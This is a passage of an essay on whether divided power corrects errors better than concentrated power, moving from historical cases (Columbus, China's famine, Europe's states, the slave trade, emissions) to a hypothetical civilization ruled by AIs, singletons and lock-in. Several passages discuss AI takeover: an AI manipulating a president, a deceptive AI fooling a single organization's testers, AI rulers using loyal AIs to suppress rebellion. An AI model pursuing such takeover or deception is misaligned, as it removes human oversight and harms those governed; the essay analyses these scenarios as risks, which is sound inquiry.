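In the Prospect essay, Columbus approached a French duke, the king of Portugal, two Spanish noblemen and finally the Spanish monarchs, who refused him once before they agreed. In Diamond's 1999 talk, published as *How to Organize a Rich and Successful Group* (Diamond 2000), Columbus instead failed in Italy, France and Portugal and was refused six times in Spain. The two noblemen were subjects of the Spanish monarchs, not independent rulers, and in both versions the monarchs refused Columbus before agreeing,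 so persistence with one court mattered at least as much as the number of courts.

Rivalry between states probably mattered more. Portugal had found the way around southern Africa in 1488, and The Christian Century attributes Spain's decision partly to worry about Portuguese competition, which an emperor of all Europe would not have faced.

The experts who advised against Columbus were also right. He put Japan about 2,400 nautical miles west of the Canary Islands, less than a quarter of the true distance, and his crews would have died at sea if an unknown continent had not been in the way. A system with many patrons works like Sah and Stiglitz's loosest rule, under which one approval is enough. Suppose that each of five patrons would independently back a good plan with probability 0.2 and a bad one with probability 0.1. The chances that somebody backs them are

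good plan: 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

bad plan: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A continent divided among many states tries far more projects than any one ruler would approve, including many that should be rejected. When Spain backed Columbus, it risked three small ships, but his voyage led to conquest and epidemics that killed most of the people of the Americas, who had no say in the decision.

### Trials, comparison, exit and conquest

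Independent states can correct errors in several ways, of which variety requires the fewest conditions. States that decide separately will usually not all make the same mistake, even if they are at war, close their borders and speak different languages. In 1961 China could buy grain from Canada and Australia because those countries had not collectivized their farms. If a world government had carried out the Great Leap everywhere, nobody would have had a surplus to sell. But independent states can still make the same mistake. Sweden and some thirty American states adopted compulsory sterilization because their experts shared the same beliefs.

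Rulers learn from this variety only if news of the results reaches them, and a common language helps a great deal. Mokyr points out that India and the Middle East were divided for much of their history without having an industrial revolution, and he thinks Europe differed because it combined many states with one community of scholars. These scholars wrote in Latin, printed their books and argued by post, so a discovery made in one country soon faced critics in all the others. The larger readership also made specialized books more worthwhile to write, since a book on astronomy takes the same effort for ten readers as for ten thousand, and a small state alone could not have supplied many.

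A state can learn by comparing itself with other countries even if ordinary people can't travel freely, as long as its rulers look abroad. In the spring of 1978 the Chinese vice premier Gu Mu toured five Western European countries and told his colleagues how far behind China was. Deng Xiaoping went to Japan and Singapore that autumn, shortly before he launched his reforms. China was still a closed dictatorship, but its leaders could learn from richer neighbours.

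People and ideas can leave a state only if they have somewhere to go and a way to get there. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's *Dialogue*, a publisher in Strasbourg reissued it in 1635, and his last great book came out in Leiden in 1638. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors. Merchants could also choose between trade routes, which kept tolls down, according to the Cato Institute's review of Scheidel's book.

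But escaping an error does not necessarily correct it. In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France and forbade ordinary Protestants to leave. Some 200,000 left anyway, many of them skilled craftsmen, and the Dutch Republic, England and Prussia took them in. France did not give Protestants legal recognition again until 1787. Their departure may have delayed that recognition, since those most willing to defy the king had gone. A government that notices its losses can also close the border, as East Germany did in 1961 after about 3 million people had left.

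Finally, stronger states can conquer those that persist in their mistakes. Diamond says that when a European prince banned firearms, either a neighbour who had kept them invaded or the prince quickly changed his mind. He contrasts this with isolated Japan, which he says gave up guns altogether. Historians of Japan dispute this because its lords kept their guns and farmers used many more to scare animals away from their crops. Still, for two centuries Japan faced little foreign pressure to improve its weapons.

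Correction by conquest depends on war or the threat of it, which disrupts the travel and trade that help people compare states and leave. It also rewards military strength, whatever a state is like to live in. Poland's worst mistake was letting any member of parliament block its decisions, which left the country too weak to defend itself. Reformers abolished this veto in 1791, but Russia preferred a weak neighbour and invaded the next year. By 1795, the absolute monarchies of Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided Poland, which had an elected king, among themselves.

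### Why China was united and Europe was not

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, trace China's repeated reunification and Europe's lasting division to the directions from which their enemies came. Before 1800, all major invasions of China came from the north, where nomads on the Eurasian steppe had better cavalry and could retreat beyond the reach of any army. Western Europe was farther from the steppe but faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east.

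Their model treats a continent as a line of length 1 with enemies beyond one or both ends. An army of size *M* costs θ*M*², and its strength falls with the distance *t* from its capital:

strength = *M* − β*t*²

Suppose β is 8 and defending an end of the line takes a strength of 1. An empire with its capital in the middle needs an army of 1 + 8 × 0.5² = 3 to protect both ends, at a cost of 9θ. Two states with capitals at the two ends need armies of only 1 each, so together they pay 2θ, leaving aside the troops they keep against each other. Threats from both sides therefore favour division. If only one end is in danger, an empire can put its capital there and pay θ out of the whole continent's taxes. A separate border state would pay the same from half the taxes and also have to arm against its neighbour.

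China's capitals fit this account. Chang'an and Beijing, both near the northern frontier and far from the richest farmland, served as capital for more than 80 percent of the years of unified rule. Using records for about two thousand years, Ko and colleagues also found that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher probability of unification in the long run. China averaged 2.5 such attacks per decade, so the effect is large. The evidence for Europe is only narrative, because the number of states there is known only by century. The theory also does not explain why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when outside threats had receded. Ko and colleagues suggest that early division let city states and the Catholic Church grow strong enough to resist later empires. Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr’s economy of ideas* warns that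 calling division self-reinforcing risks circular reasoning, and notes that division looked very unstable in the seventeenth century.

Unified China avoided wars between its regions and could tax people lightly. In 1750 its government collected about 12 grams of silver per person, compared with a European average of 58. But when an empire collapsed, it collapsed everywhere at once. China's population fell by roughly 30 million during the Mongol conquest in the thirteenth century. After the fall of Rome, Europe as a whole had only one comparable collapse, the Black Death. Ko and colleagues argue that China lost knowledge along with people in these collapses, which repeatedly interrupted its progress.

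This fits Sah's point that concentrated power widens the spread of results. But China also had more dangerous neighbours, and the comparison cannot fully separate their effect from that of unity. Some evidence from before about 600 favours unity as the cause. Both regions went through imperial and then divided periods, and their populations seem to have varied about equally, although China already bordered the steppe. But the figures for those centuries are very rough, and invasions are not the same thing as policy errors.

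### The price of competition

Mokyr accepts that Europe's division did it great harm, through warfare, protectionism and failures to coordinate. The political scientist Jack Levy found at least one great power at war in about 95 percent of the years of the sixteenth century and 78 percent of those of the eighteenth. Europe's wars were more frequent than China's but usually less deadly. Ko and colleagues count two wars in Europe before 1750 that killed more than five million people, and five in China, though all such figures are speculative. That comparison ends before industrial weapons, and the First World War, which began among European states, killed more than 15 million people. Stanford News describes Scheidel's 1,500 years of violent competition as lasting until the Second World War.

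A united empire could also move resources to where people needed them. When drought struck northern China in 1743, the Qing government brought in grain from other provinces and fed the affected counties for months. European rulers facing a shortage often banned grain exports to their neighbours.

Competition spread the Atlantic slave trade as well. Portugal began it, and the Dutch, English, French and Danes founded companies to take a share. They and others shipped about 12.5 million Africans across the ocean. Unified empires such as Rome also had slavery, but division among states made the Atlantic trade hard for any one of them to stop. In 1526 King Afonso I of Kongo complained to the king of Portugal that merchants were carrying off his people, even the sons of noblemen. He soon settled for officials who would check that captives had been lawfully enslaved. His kingdom relied on Portuguese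 goods, and the merchants could buy captives from its neighbours instead. Defenders of the trade in Britain's Parliament likewise argued that if Britain withdrew, France would take its place. They were partly right, because about a quarter of all captives left Africa after Britain's ban of 1807, mostly in Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships.

Scheidel himself says that Europe's growing wealth, knowledge and power to dominate others were inseparable. If so, anyone who credits competition between states with the steam engine cannot treat the slave trade as unrelated to that competition.

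### When no state gains by stopping first

Greenhouse gas emissions are a purer case of an error that competition sustains, because every state can see the harm and still have reason to continue. Suppose that the world consists of two equal states. Cutting emissions costs the state that does it 3 units, and each cut brings both states 2 units of benefit from a milder climate. One state's result then depends on what both do:

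| | The other state cuts | The other state does not |
|---|---|---|
| **It cuts** | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| **It does not cut** | 2 | 0 |

A state is better off by 1 if it does not cut, whatever the other state does. If both states therefore choose not to cut, each ends up with 0, although each would have had 1 if both had cut. Better information does not help, since neither state has misunderstood anything.

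A single government ruling both territories would make the cut, because the total benefit of 4 exceeds the cost of 3. If *N* equal states share that benefit, each state's share of the benefit from its own cut falls to 4/*N*, which exceeds 3 only when *N* is 1. Military spending works the same way in Ko and colleagues' model. With no enemy outside the continent, an empire needs no army, while competing states keep armies even though all of them would gain by reducing them together.

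States can escape this trap by changing the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that did not join. Every country eventually joined. In the table, any penalty larger than 1 for not cutting makes cutting the better choice. The climate agreements contain no comparable penalty, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 percent between 1990 and 2024.

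The other solution is to make cutting emissions cheaper. If the cost in the table fell from 3 to below 2, each state would cut emissions for its own benefit. German subsidies created a large market for solar panels in the 2000s, Chinese manufacturers competed to supply it, and prices fell by about 90 percent over the following decade. Neither country needed the other's permission to begin. Rivalry between states prolongs the problem, but it has also produced some of the best means of solving it.

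### Who bears the harm

Division into many states best corrects errors that soon hurt the state making them while neighbours that act differently visibly prosper, as when a ruler bans printing or neglects his army. Division corrects errors poorly when they strengthen a state against its rivals or harm mainly outsiders, as slave trading and emissions do, because a state that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage. When a state harms its own powerless subjects, the effect of division is uncertain. France persecuted Protestants for a century even though its neighbours profited from the refugees, and China had independent neighbours throughout the Great Leap Forward.

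Unity removes the incentive to push harm onto other states, but a single government can still ignore harm within its own borders. To irrigate cotton, Soviet planners in the 1960s diverted the two rivers that fed the Aral Sea. The whole lake lay inside the Soviet Union, so Moscow governed both the farmers who gained and the fishing towns that lost. It valued the cotton more than the fishing, and by 1991 the lake had lost about half its area.

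After the Soviet Union broke up, five independent states shared the rivers that fed the Aral Sea. In 2005 Kazakhstan finished a dam that kept one river's water in the small northern part of the lake, which lay within its own territory. The water rose and the fishing boats returned. The much larger southern part depended on a river that several countries used for irrigation, and none of them had much reason to leave water in it for the others. The eastern basin of the southern part dried up completely in 2014.

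## What has been inferred from this history about a civilization of AIs?

The argument that leads from human states to a civilization of AIs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human states that concentrated power corrected their large errors worse than states that divided it.
2. They did so for reasons we can identify, such as officials' fear of reporting failure and the lack of anyone who could overrule the ruler.
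3. The same reasons would hold among AIs.
4. A civilization of AIs that succeeds humanity should therefore divide power among many agents.

Writers on AI tend to assert parts of this argument without setting it out in full, and most are really asking how humans should govern with AI. Naam wants billions of people to have access to powerful AIs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries about dictators who use AI. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he calls it "extremely unlikely" that a single computer will kill everyone and take over. The Foresight Institute, which funds technology research, published *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay about possible networks of humans, AIs and hybrids of the two.

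Fewer authors discuss AIs that rule in their own right. Bostrom counts a superintelligent machine among the possible singletons. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have drafted a paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. A 2023 essay in the magazine Palladium predicts that self-improving AI will produce a new ecosystem of life that may have no place for natural humans. People could be safer when many of them have AI, but a civilization of many AIs without people might still correct its errors badly.

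### Which errors, and for what reasons?

The first premise fits famine well, as the contrast between China and independent India shows. It fits moral errors less well, since some absolute monarchies acted against slavery before the United States did. Centralized states weren't always slower to change policy either. China dropped zero-COVID within weeks, while the American ban on asbestos took decades.

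This complicates applying the history to AIs. A civilization of AIs might never misjudge a harvest, and its worst mistakes might be about which beings matter. Human history provides the least evidence that pluralism helps correct mistakes of that kind.

The second premise is true, but it combines causes that call for different remedies. Mao received false harvest figures, and he punished the minister who told him they were false. Stalin learned that peasants were starving and went on taking their grain. Honest reports would have helped a misinformed ruler who was willing to listen, but only someone with the power to overrule Stalin could have stopped him. Whether the history applies to AIs depends on which of these causes did most of the harm, and historians disagree about that even for the Chinese famine.

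### Harari and the overloaded centre

In *Nexus* (2024), Harari thinks power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating, so he explains disasters by the information that connects people rather than by the psychology of individual rulers. According to Barcelona City Council's review of the book, he sees democracy as a decentralized information network in which parliaments, governments, courts, newspapers and universities keep one another in check through "self-correcting mechanisms". According to Philosophy Now, he also regards science as largely self-correcting, and religion and totalitarianism as largely not.

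Harari's explanation of the Soviet Union's failure counts against the inference that AIs should also be plural. He blames the human officials at the centre, who could not process all their information, and he told Spotmedia that centralized networks might become superior if AIs replaced those officials. Harari (2018) had already written in *The Atlantic* that democracy's success in the twentieth century depended on technological conditions that might not last. If overload was the main reason centralized states corrected errors badly, the third premise fails on Harari's account.

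Information overload does not seem to have been the main problem in China. Faster analysis would have improved the grain quotas, but an AI in Beijing working from the provinces' reports would have received the same inflated figures as everyone else. Mao also rejected Peng Dehuai's warning. An AI that no one can overrule could do the same, however much information it can process.

Harari also argues that centralization makes it easier for an AI to gain power. In the United States, an AI might manipulate the president and still face Congress, the courts, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". This is a good reason for humans to avoid dictatorship while they still govern, but it isn't evidence about how well AIs would correct their own errors once they had taken over.

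In Philosophy Now, a reviewer of Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus* warns that an AI that replaced all other sources of information could not correct itself because it would not know what it was missing. Johnson (2025), in *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*, says we do not need self-correcting mechanisms for what Harari calls "alien intelligence".

### Who has to prove what?

Naam argues from history that anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous for a plural world must produce "extremely strong evidence (not just hypotheticals)". Plural societies, he says, have proved resilient and have done the most for people's welfare and freedom, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He thinks the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

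But the history Naam cites is mainly evidence about free opposition, which a singleton could allow. It therefore counts against a dictatorial singleton much more than against a democratic one. It also gives little support for a world of many AIs if each is a dictator over its own territory. And nobody has observed a world government of any kind.

The lack of precedents also weakens the case for plurality, because humanity has never lived with billions of people who each control a very powerful AI. Naam replies that the printing press, the internet and mobile phones also did harm and still made life better overall. But none of those technologies could kill a large part of humanity. A reader who commented on Naam's piece suggested imagining "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons", and governments have worked hard to keep the number of nuclear powers small. Naam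 is right that a century of tyranny is better evidence than a thought experiment, but it is evidence about the dangers of concentrated power, and we can't use it to estimate the dangers of spreading power widely.

The Foresight essay claims less than Naam does, arguing only that people have neglected plural scenarios, and it appeals to history only briefly. It associates "unipolar governance" with totalitarianism and genocide, and says large institutions have often drifted from their purpose and stifled innovation. Its other arguments against a single power depend less on history. If one organization held supreme power, ruthless people would compete hardest to lead it. Rival countries that saw it forming might attack before it was complete. The organization would also have fewer outsiders testing its systems, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily. After companies release AI models,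 the public often finds faults that the companies' own testers missed, much as newspapers find hunger that officials have not reported.

The essay also suggests a way that many agents might escape the traps that keep competing states from cutting emissions or giving up weapons. Andrew Critch and his colleagues have studied programs that can read one another's code before deciding whether to cooperate. In the earlier example, a state lost 1 unit if it cut emissions alone, and each state gained 1 if both cut. Suppose each state hands the decision to a program that cuts if and only if it can confirm that the other will. Neither state can then benefit from cuts the other makes alone, so either both cut and gain 1 or neither cuts and both get 0. Both do better by adopting such a program. Human governments cannot make promises that others can check this way. The method works only if each side can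 be sure that the code it has read is the code that will run.

### The case for a single agent

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that some problems may be unsolvable while independent powers remain. Arms races waste resources even without war, and future weapons could make them fatal. Powers that expand into space may race to claim it and use up much of what they reach, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. A state that gets far ahead in technology could take almost everything for itself, whereas a singleton that people had agreed on beforehand might share the gains more fairly.

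His last example is evolution. When agents compete and reproduce, those best at doing so become more common, whether or not their lives contain anything of value. A singleton could change what leads to success. Independent powers would find this hard, since any that held back for moral reasons would lose ground to the rest. The human record supports this part of the case fairly well, because competition between states helped keep the Atlantic slave trade going.

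Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid and tend to expand its own powers like a large human bureaucracy. This challenges the third premise, because the faults of Mao's government may have come from human ambition and fear, which a machine designed differently might not share.

Bostrom accepts that a bad singleton would face none of the emigration, competition or invasion that can correct a failing state today. It might also last forever if surveillance and control of minds let it suppress every challenge. This would be lock-in, in which values or institutions cannot change for a very long time. An error's total harm grows the longer it lasts, so under lock-in even an error that did little damage each year could become the worst in history.

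Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself as a safeguard. China's policy trials are a modest example, and they also show the safeguard's weakness. Anhui's farmers discovered a remedy for the famine in 1961, but Mao could still forbid it. Variety that depends on a ruler's permission is most useful when the ruler is willing to learn from it, but a society with such a ruler has the least need for the safeguard.

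The Palladium essay argues that a singleton could not last. It claims that every mind and government we know of has internal divisions, and that the parts cooperate mainly against outside resistance. Once a singleton had no enemies, its parts would compete for control, and its original values would not survive the struggle. Its success would also change the world so much that those values no longer clearly applied. The essay adds that theorems in logic, such as Gödel's, seem to prevent any consistent system from fully modelling its own consequences.

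The theorems support the argument less than they seem to, because a system can behave reliably without being able to prove that it will. The rest of the argument generalizes from human minds and governments to AIs, as the argument for plurality also does. Even if it is correct, it gives little reassurance that errors would be corrected. Mao's China had many factions, yet he could still block household farming until he died. A singleton that fell apart after a thousand years would have had a long time to do harm, and the civil war that ended it would favour the strongest faction over the wisest.

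Plurality is also dangerous, because one bad actor may be enough to ruin everything. The AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* points out that wider access to advanced AI makes it more likely that someone will use it to do harm, while tight control increases the risk of misuse by those at the top. Which risk is greater depends on how common bad actors are and how much damage one of them could do.

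### How many people should hold power?

*The value of moral diversity*, by the research organization Forethought, tries to quantify this trade-off by asking how many people should share power after AI has made civilization vastly richer. It assumes that any two powerholders differ about as much as two randomly chosen living humans, and that the correct moral view is linear, meaning that twice the resources can produce twice the value.

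In the main model, society auctions off the resources of space. Most powerholders are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in our own galaxy and care little about the others. A few are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill distant galaxies with many kinds of flourishing beings. By assumption, theirs is the correct goal. A few others are "rivals", who want the same galaxies for something incompatible, such as leaving them untouched or filling them with copies of themselves. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources, the future achieves this share of its possible value:

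*B* / (*R* + *B*)

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A lone dictator is then almost certainly neither, and the distant galaxies go to waste. With *N* powerholders, the expected share is

½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ)

This comes to about 1 percent with 100 powerholders, 43 percent with 10,000 and nearly 50 percent with 100,000. Adding more powerholders after that makes almost no difference, because it adds as many rivals as bodhisattvas.

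Forethought then adds "destroyers", people who would wreck the future if they could, for example by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through the universe. A single destroyer reduces the value to zero. If a proportion *d* of powerholders are destroyers, the expected share becomes

½ × [(1 − *d*)ᴺ − (0.9998 − *d*)ᴺ]

Forethought guesses that *d* lies somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Keeping the other proportions fixed and varying *d* within that range gives these results:

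| Proportion of destroyers | Value with 100 powerholders | With 10,000 | With 1,000,000 | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 16% | 0% | about 5,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 43% | 18% | about 26,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 43% | 50% | about 49,500 |

The proportion of destroyers changes by a factor of 10,000 between the top and bottom rows, but the best number of powerholders changes only by a factor of nine. The loss from having too many powerholders varies far more. A million powerholders do about as well as possible if destroyers are very rare, but lose everything if destroyers are common. Naam's world would give power to billions of people, and 8 billion people would include about 80 destroyers even at the lowest rate. His proposal is therefore safe only if no single person can destroy everything. Forethought thinks this is probably true, because other powerholders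 would see the danger and could demand guarantees before letting anyone leave the solar system.

Other benefits of diversity require fewer or more people. Powerholders may reflect better on their values if they have equals who disagree with them. A dictator's companions depend on him, so they have reason to flatter him, and his AIs may flatter him too. Forethought expects most of this gain to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between 10 and 100, because a few dozen people with different ideas are enough to challenge one another. The powerholders must also be independent, and Mao's dozens of senior colleagues at Lushan were not, because he could ruin any of them.

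With more powerholders, it is more likely that one of them holds a rare moral view containing an insight that everyone else has missed. Forethought expects this benefit to stop growing at about 10,000 powerholders, because a group that size would probably include someone who would order AIs to search every known system of values for such insights, even without believing in any of those systems.

Larger numbers also help people pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose that each person gets 1 unit of value from spending on a private project, but only *m* units when anyone spends the same amount on a common good. If all *N* people agree to pay for the common good, each of them gets *N* × *m*, so the agreement is worthwhile when

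*N* × *m* > 1

Forethought guesses that *m* is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one millionth and 1. If so, a hundred powerholders could fund about a third of such goods, 10,000 could fund two-thirds, and a million could fund nearly all of them. But each powerholder would do better by letting the others pay, so the agreement needs enforcement.

Forethought's essay estimates an optimum of 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders, but with low confidence. It calls the rate of destroyers a "wild guess" and puts bodhisattvas anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. The estimate leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups to bring bad people to the top, and the essay says the true optimum is probably higher for such reasons. It also acknowledges that the members of a small group that seized power would be much more alike than randomly chosen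 people. The most robust result is probably that one ruler, or a handful of similar ones, is far too few.

That result concerns how many people with different values share power, which is separate from how many governments there are. A million powerholders could be citizens of one democratic world republic, and a single government could enforce their agreements more easily. A million AIs with identical values would count as one powerholder in this model, even if each ruled its own planet.

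### Would wiser rulers agree anyway?

The number of powerholders would matter much less if everyone who thought carefully enough came to the same correct values and acted on them. Even a world dictator could then be expected to do this, given very good AI advisers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts believed in this kind of convergence. The end of slavery and the spread of democracy seem to support their view, since societies that once disagreed deeply have moved toward similar values.

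Forethought considers this weak evidence, partly because any history looks like progress to the people whose values it produced. It also offers explanations for the agreement other than moral insight. Liberal values may have spread because of who happened to industrialize first and who won the Second World War. They may suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could lose their advantage once human labour has no economic value. Countries may also have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. The Mormon Church, for instance, gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, after its president announced a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

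Even real progress may not continue, because much of it came from victims who protested and organized, and a future society could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain. Progress on some questions can also hide decline on others. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year.

People could also agree less as civilization becomes more powerful. People with different ideas of a good life can all support better health now, because health is useful for almost any purpose. If technology let them pursue their ultimate aims directly, someone who valued only pleasure might want a world of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who valued satisfying people's desires could find nearly worthless. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same place are still close together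 after ten metres whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart.

Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people whose values remain different. Those who want an ordinary human utopia could have the Milky Way and those who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies, so each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Britain's payment to its slave owners in 1833 was similar, although the owners had no right to refuse. Such a trade can fail even when one side is willing to pay, as Lincoln's offer to Delaware's slave owners did.

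Trade of this kind needs several powerholders, and concentrating power makes it less likely that any powerholder has the right values. But powerholders can also threaten one another. Someone who cares nothing for animals could promise to torture them unless an animal lover hands over resources. On moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, carrying out a few such threats could outweigh most of the good in the future. A legal system could forbid them, but Forethought is not sure that all the parties would accept one or that it would last.

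## Where does the comparison between human states and AI civilizations fail?

The inference from states to AIs assumes that what kept Mao and Stalin from correcting their errors would also hinder an AI ruler. Some of those obstacles probably would not, because AI subordinates might have no reason to lie and machines can process far more information than a ministry can. But other differences would make correction harder. An AI ruler might never die, might govern copies of itself and might face no rivals, and it might not recognize any harm from its worst mistakes.

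### Subordinates with no reason to lie

Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests because their interests differed from Mao's. An official could lose his career for reporting a poor harvest, while the villagers were the ones who suffered if he exaggerated it. An AI ruler could govern through copies of itself or through AIs built to share its goals. These subordinates would gain nothing by deceiving it, because they would want the same results.

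This could matter a great deal, since small exaggerations grow as reports pass through many offices. China's grain harvest in 1958 was about 200 million tons, and Mao's vice premier guaranteed him at least 375 million. Five levels of officials could have produced that gap if each had added only 13.4 percent:

200 × 1.134⁵ ≈ 375

Some officials lied far more brazenly than that, but an error of this size did not require it.

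Human rulers also have to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones. The working paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how this choice can trap a dictator. Repression makes him safer for the moment but raises the stakes later, so he picks subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence. He is then more likely to choose a bad policy, and he ends up in an "informational bubble". The paper mentions the Great Leap Forward as a case in which better-informed subordinates could not stop the leader. An AI ruler might avoid the trap by building subordinates that are both loyal and competent.

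Truthful reports help only if the ruler is willing to act on them. Honest subordinates would probably have shortened the Chinese famine, but they would have done much less for Ukraine, because Stalin already knew that peasants were starving.

Subordinates that fully shared an AI ruler's goals would also have little reason to disobey it, and disobedience has corrected some large errors. Wan Li protected villages in Anhui that had broken the ban on household farming, and Tanzanian farmers neglected the communal fields until officials divided them. Shared goals would make it easier to correct policies based on wrong facts, because a loyal subordinate could explain the mistake. But they would make it harder to correct the ruler's values, because its subordinates would hold the same values and nobody in the government would object.

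There is good evidence that false reports worsened the Chinese famine, but there is no evidence yet that an AI ruler's subordinates would share its goals. Whether they did would depend on how the ruler built them. If it rewarded the reports it liked, as Mao did, they might well flatter it.

### Would more computing power answer Hayek?

Hayek thought central planners would always lack knowledge of local and fast-changing circumstances. An AI in every field and workshop could measure soil, stocks and machinery all day and send the results to a centre that could process them all. The Tanzanian planners, who spent a day on each village, had nothing comparable. Greater computing power seems a good answer to Hayek's objection for facts that a sensor can record.

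Some facts are harder for a planner to collect because they emerge only when people act. When tin becomes scarce, its users may not know how much they can do without until the price rises and they start looking for substitutes. A planner could ask them, but anyone who expects a ration has reason to exaggerate their needs. AIs that shared the planner's goals would answer honestly, but they would still have to look for substitutes to find out how much tin they needed.

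Intelligent machines would also be harder to plan for than farmers. Suppose a civilization contains a million AIs and its planner has as much computing power as a thousand of them. The planner then has to predict minds that together have a thousand times its computing power. It could avoid this problem by keeping most of the hardware for itself, but the other AIs would then be worse at discovering anything it had missed.

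Distance limits a planner too. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a ruler on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply from there. It would have to leave most decisions to local agents, however powerful its computers were. That would be devolution like China's, which does not by itself protect anyone from the ruler's mistakes.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI may leave autocrats worse informed by reinforcing their "ideologies and fantasies". A ruler may use algorithms to find out what his subjects think without holding elections or allowing open debate, but the algorithms are trained on what people dare to say. Suppose that 30 percent of the population dislike a policy and only one in ten of them says so. The records then show 3 percent opposed, however many messages the algorithm processes. Democracies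 also have biased algorithms, but the people harmed there can protest and have some chance of redress. In an autocracy, the people at the top may not see the bias.

Farrell and his co-authors wrote about human autocrats with frightened subjects, so the argument applies to an AI ruler only if it punishes dissent or trains its advisers to please it. Flattery alone can do a lot of damage. The non-profit CyberPeace, describing 2026 research from MIT and the University of Washington, explains how a chatbot user can drift into delusion. The user mentions a half-formed belief, the chatbot agrees, and the user comes back more confident and hears agreement again. If a ruler lets each agreement double its odds of being right, five agreements turn even odds into

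2⁵ : 1 = 32 : 1

although the adviser would have agreed whatever the truth was.

Computing power would therefore make it easier to notice errors in anything measurable, as long as the ruler did not corrupt its own data. Both sides rely mostly on argument, since nobody has run a whole economy with AI. But the Soviet census of 1937 and China's provincial growth figures support one step of the case against, because they show how fear and ambition distort official data.

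### A ruler that does not die

China returned to household farming only after Mao died, and the deaths of other autocrats have changed their countries' growth, sometimes for the worse, but an AI ruler need not die. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual work that people can do) would make it possible to preserve almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

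They start with storage. Human institutions lose sight of their founders' aims partly because the founders die and leave ambiguous instructions. A civilization with advanced AI could keep a far more detailed record, and perhaps digital copies of the founders' minds for later generations to consult. Digital records can last because copies can repair one another. Suppose that a civilization keeps nine copies of a file of a billion bits, compares them once a year and restores each bit to the majority value. If a bit in any one copy has a one in a million chance of flipping during the year, the file loses that bit only when at least five copies flip at once. There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine, so the expected number of bits lost in a billion years is

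10⁹ bits × 10⁹ years × 126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the civilization would have to store them far apart.

Next, the civilization needs AIs that act on the record. It could compare each AI with a stored original, reset any that had drifted and have many systems check important decisions. Finally, it has to prevent rebellion and survive disasters. An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could use loyal AIs as its police and army, so it would not depend on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim such an institution is feasible, which leaves open whether anyone will build one.

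The weakest step is probably the move from storing a goal to applying it. Suppose the founders wanted everyone to be free, and a million years later the civilization has to decide whether two minds that share half their memories are one person or two. Even a perfect record of the founders' goal may not answer this. A stored copy of a founder would not understand the question at first, and after studying it for a thousand years, the copy might no longer think like the founder. The civilization could adopt a fixed rule, such as teaching the copy for a year, recording its answer and then resetting it. That procedure would be stable even if its answers would have horrified the founders, and if nobody could change it, it would itself be a kind of lock-in.

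The argument also assumes that someone can build AIs that reliably pursue a chosen goal. If nobody can, lock-in might still happen, because an AI that acquired some other goal could preserve it by the same means.

Lasting so long would require an extraordinarily low failure rate. A regime with a 1 percent chance of collapse in each century has even odds of surviving for about 7,000 years. For even odds of surviving a million years, the chance per century must fall to about one in 14,000. No human institution provides evidence of a rate close to that. Holden Karnofsky thinks lock-in is possible, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but its argument also depends on machines that nobody has built.

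Immortal rulers would make large errors harder to correct. There is strong evidence that records can be stored, but only weak evidence about how the AIs using them would behave. Lock-in would also protect good values from being overturned, whereas death removes good human rulers as well as bad ones.

### Many copies and few opinions

A civilization of many AIs may sound pluralist, but its members could all make the same mistakes. Sah's case for dividing power assumed that officials err independently, so that the average error of *n* officials has a variance of σ²/*n*. If the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger:

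σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The group is therefore only as reliable as a smaller number of independent judges, which is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

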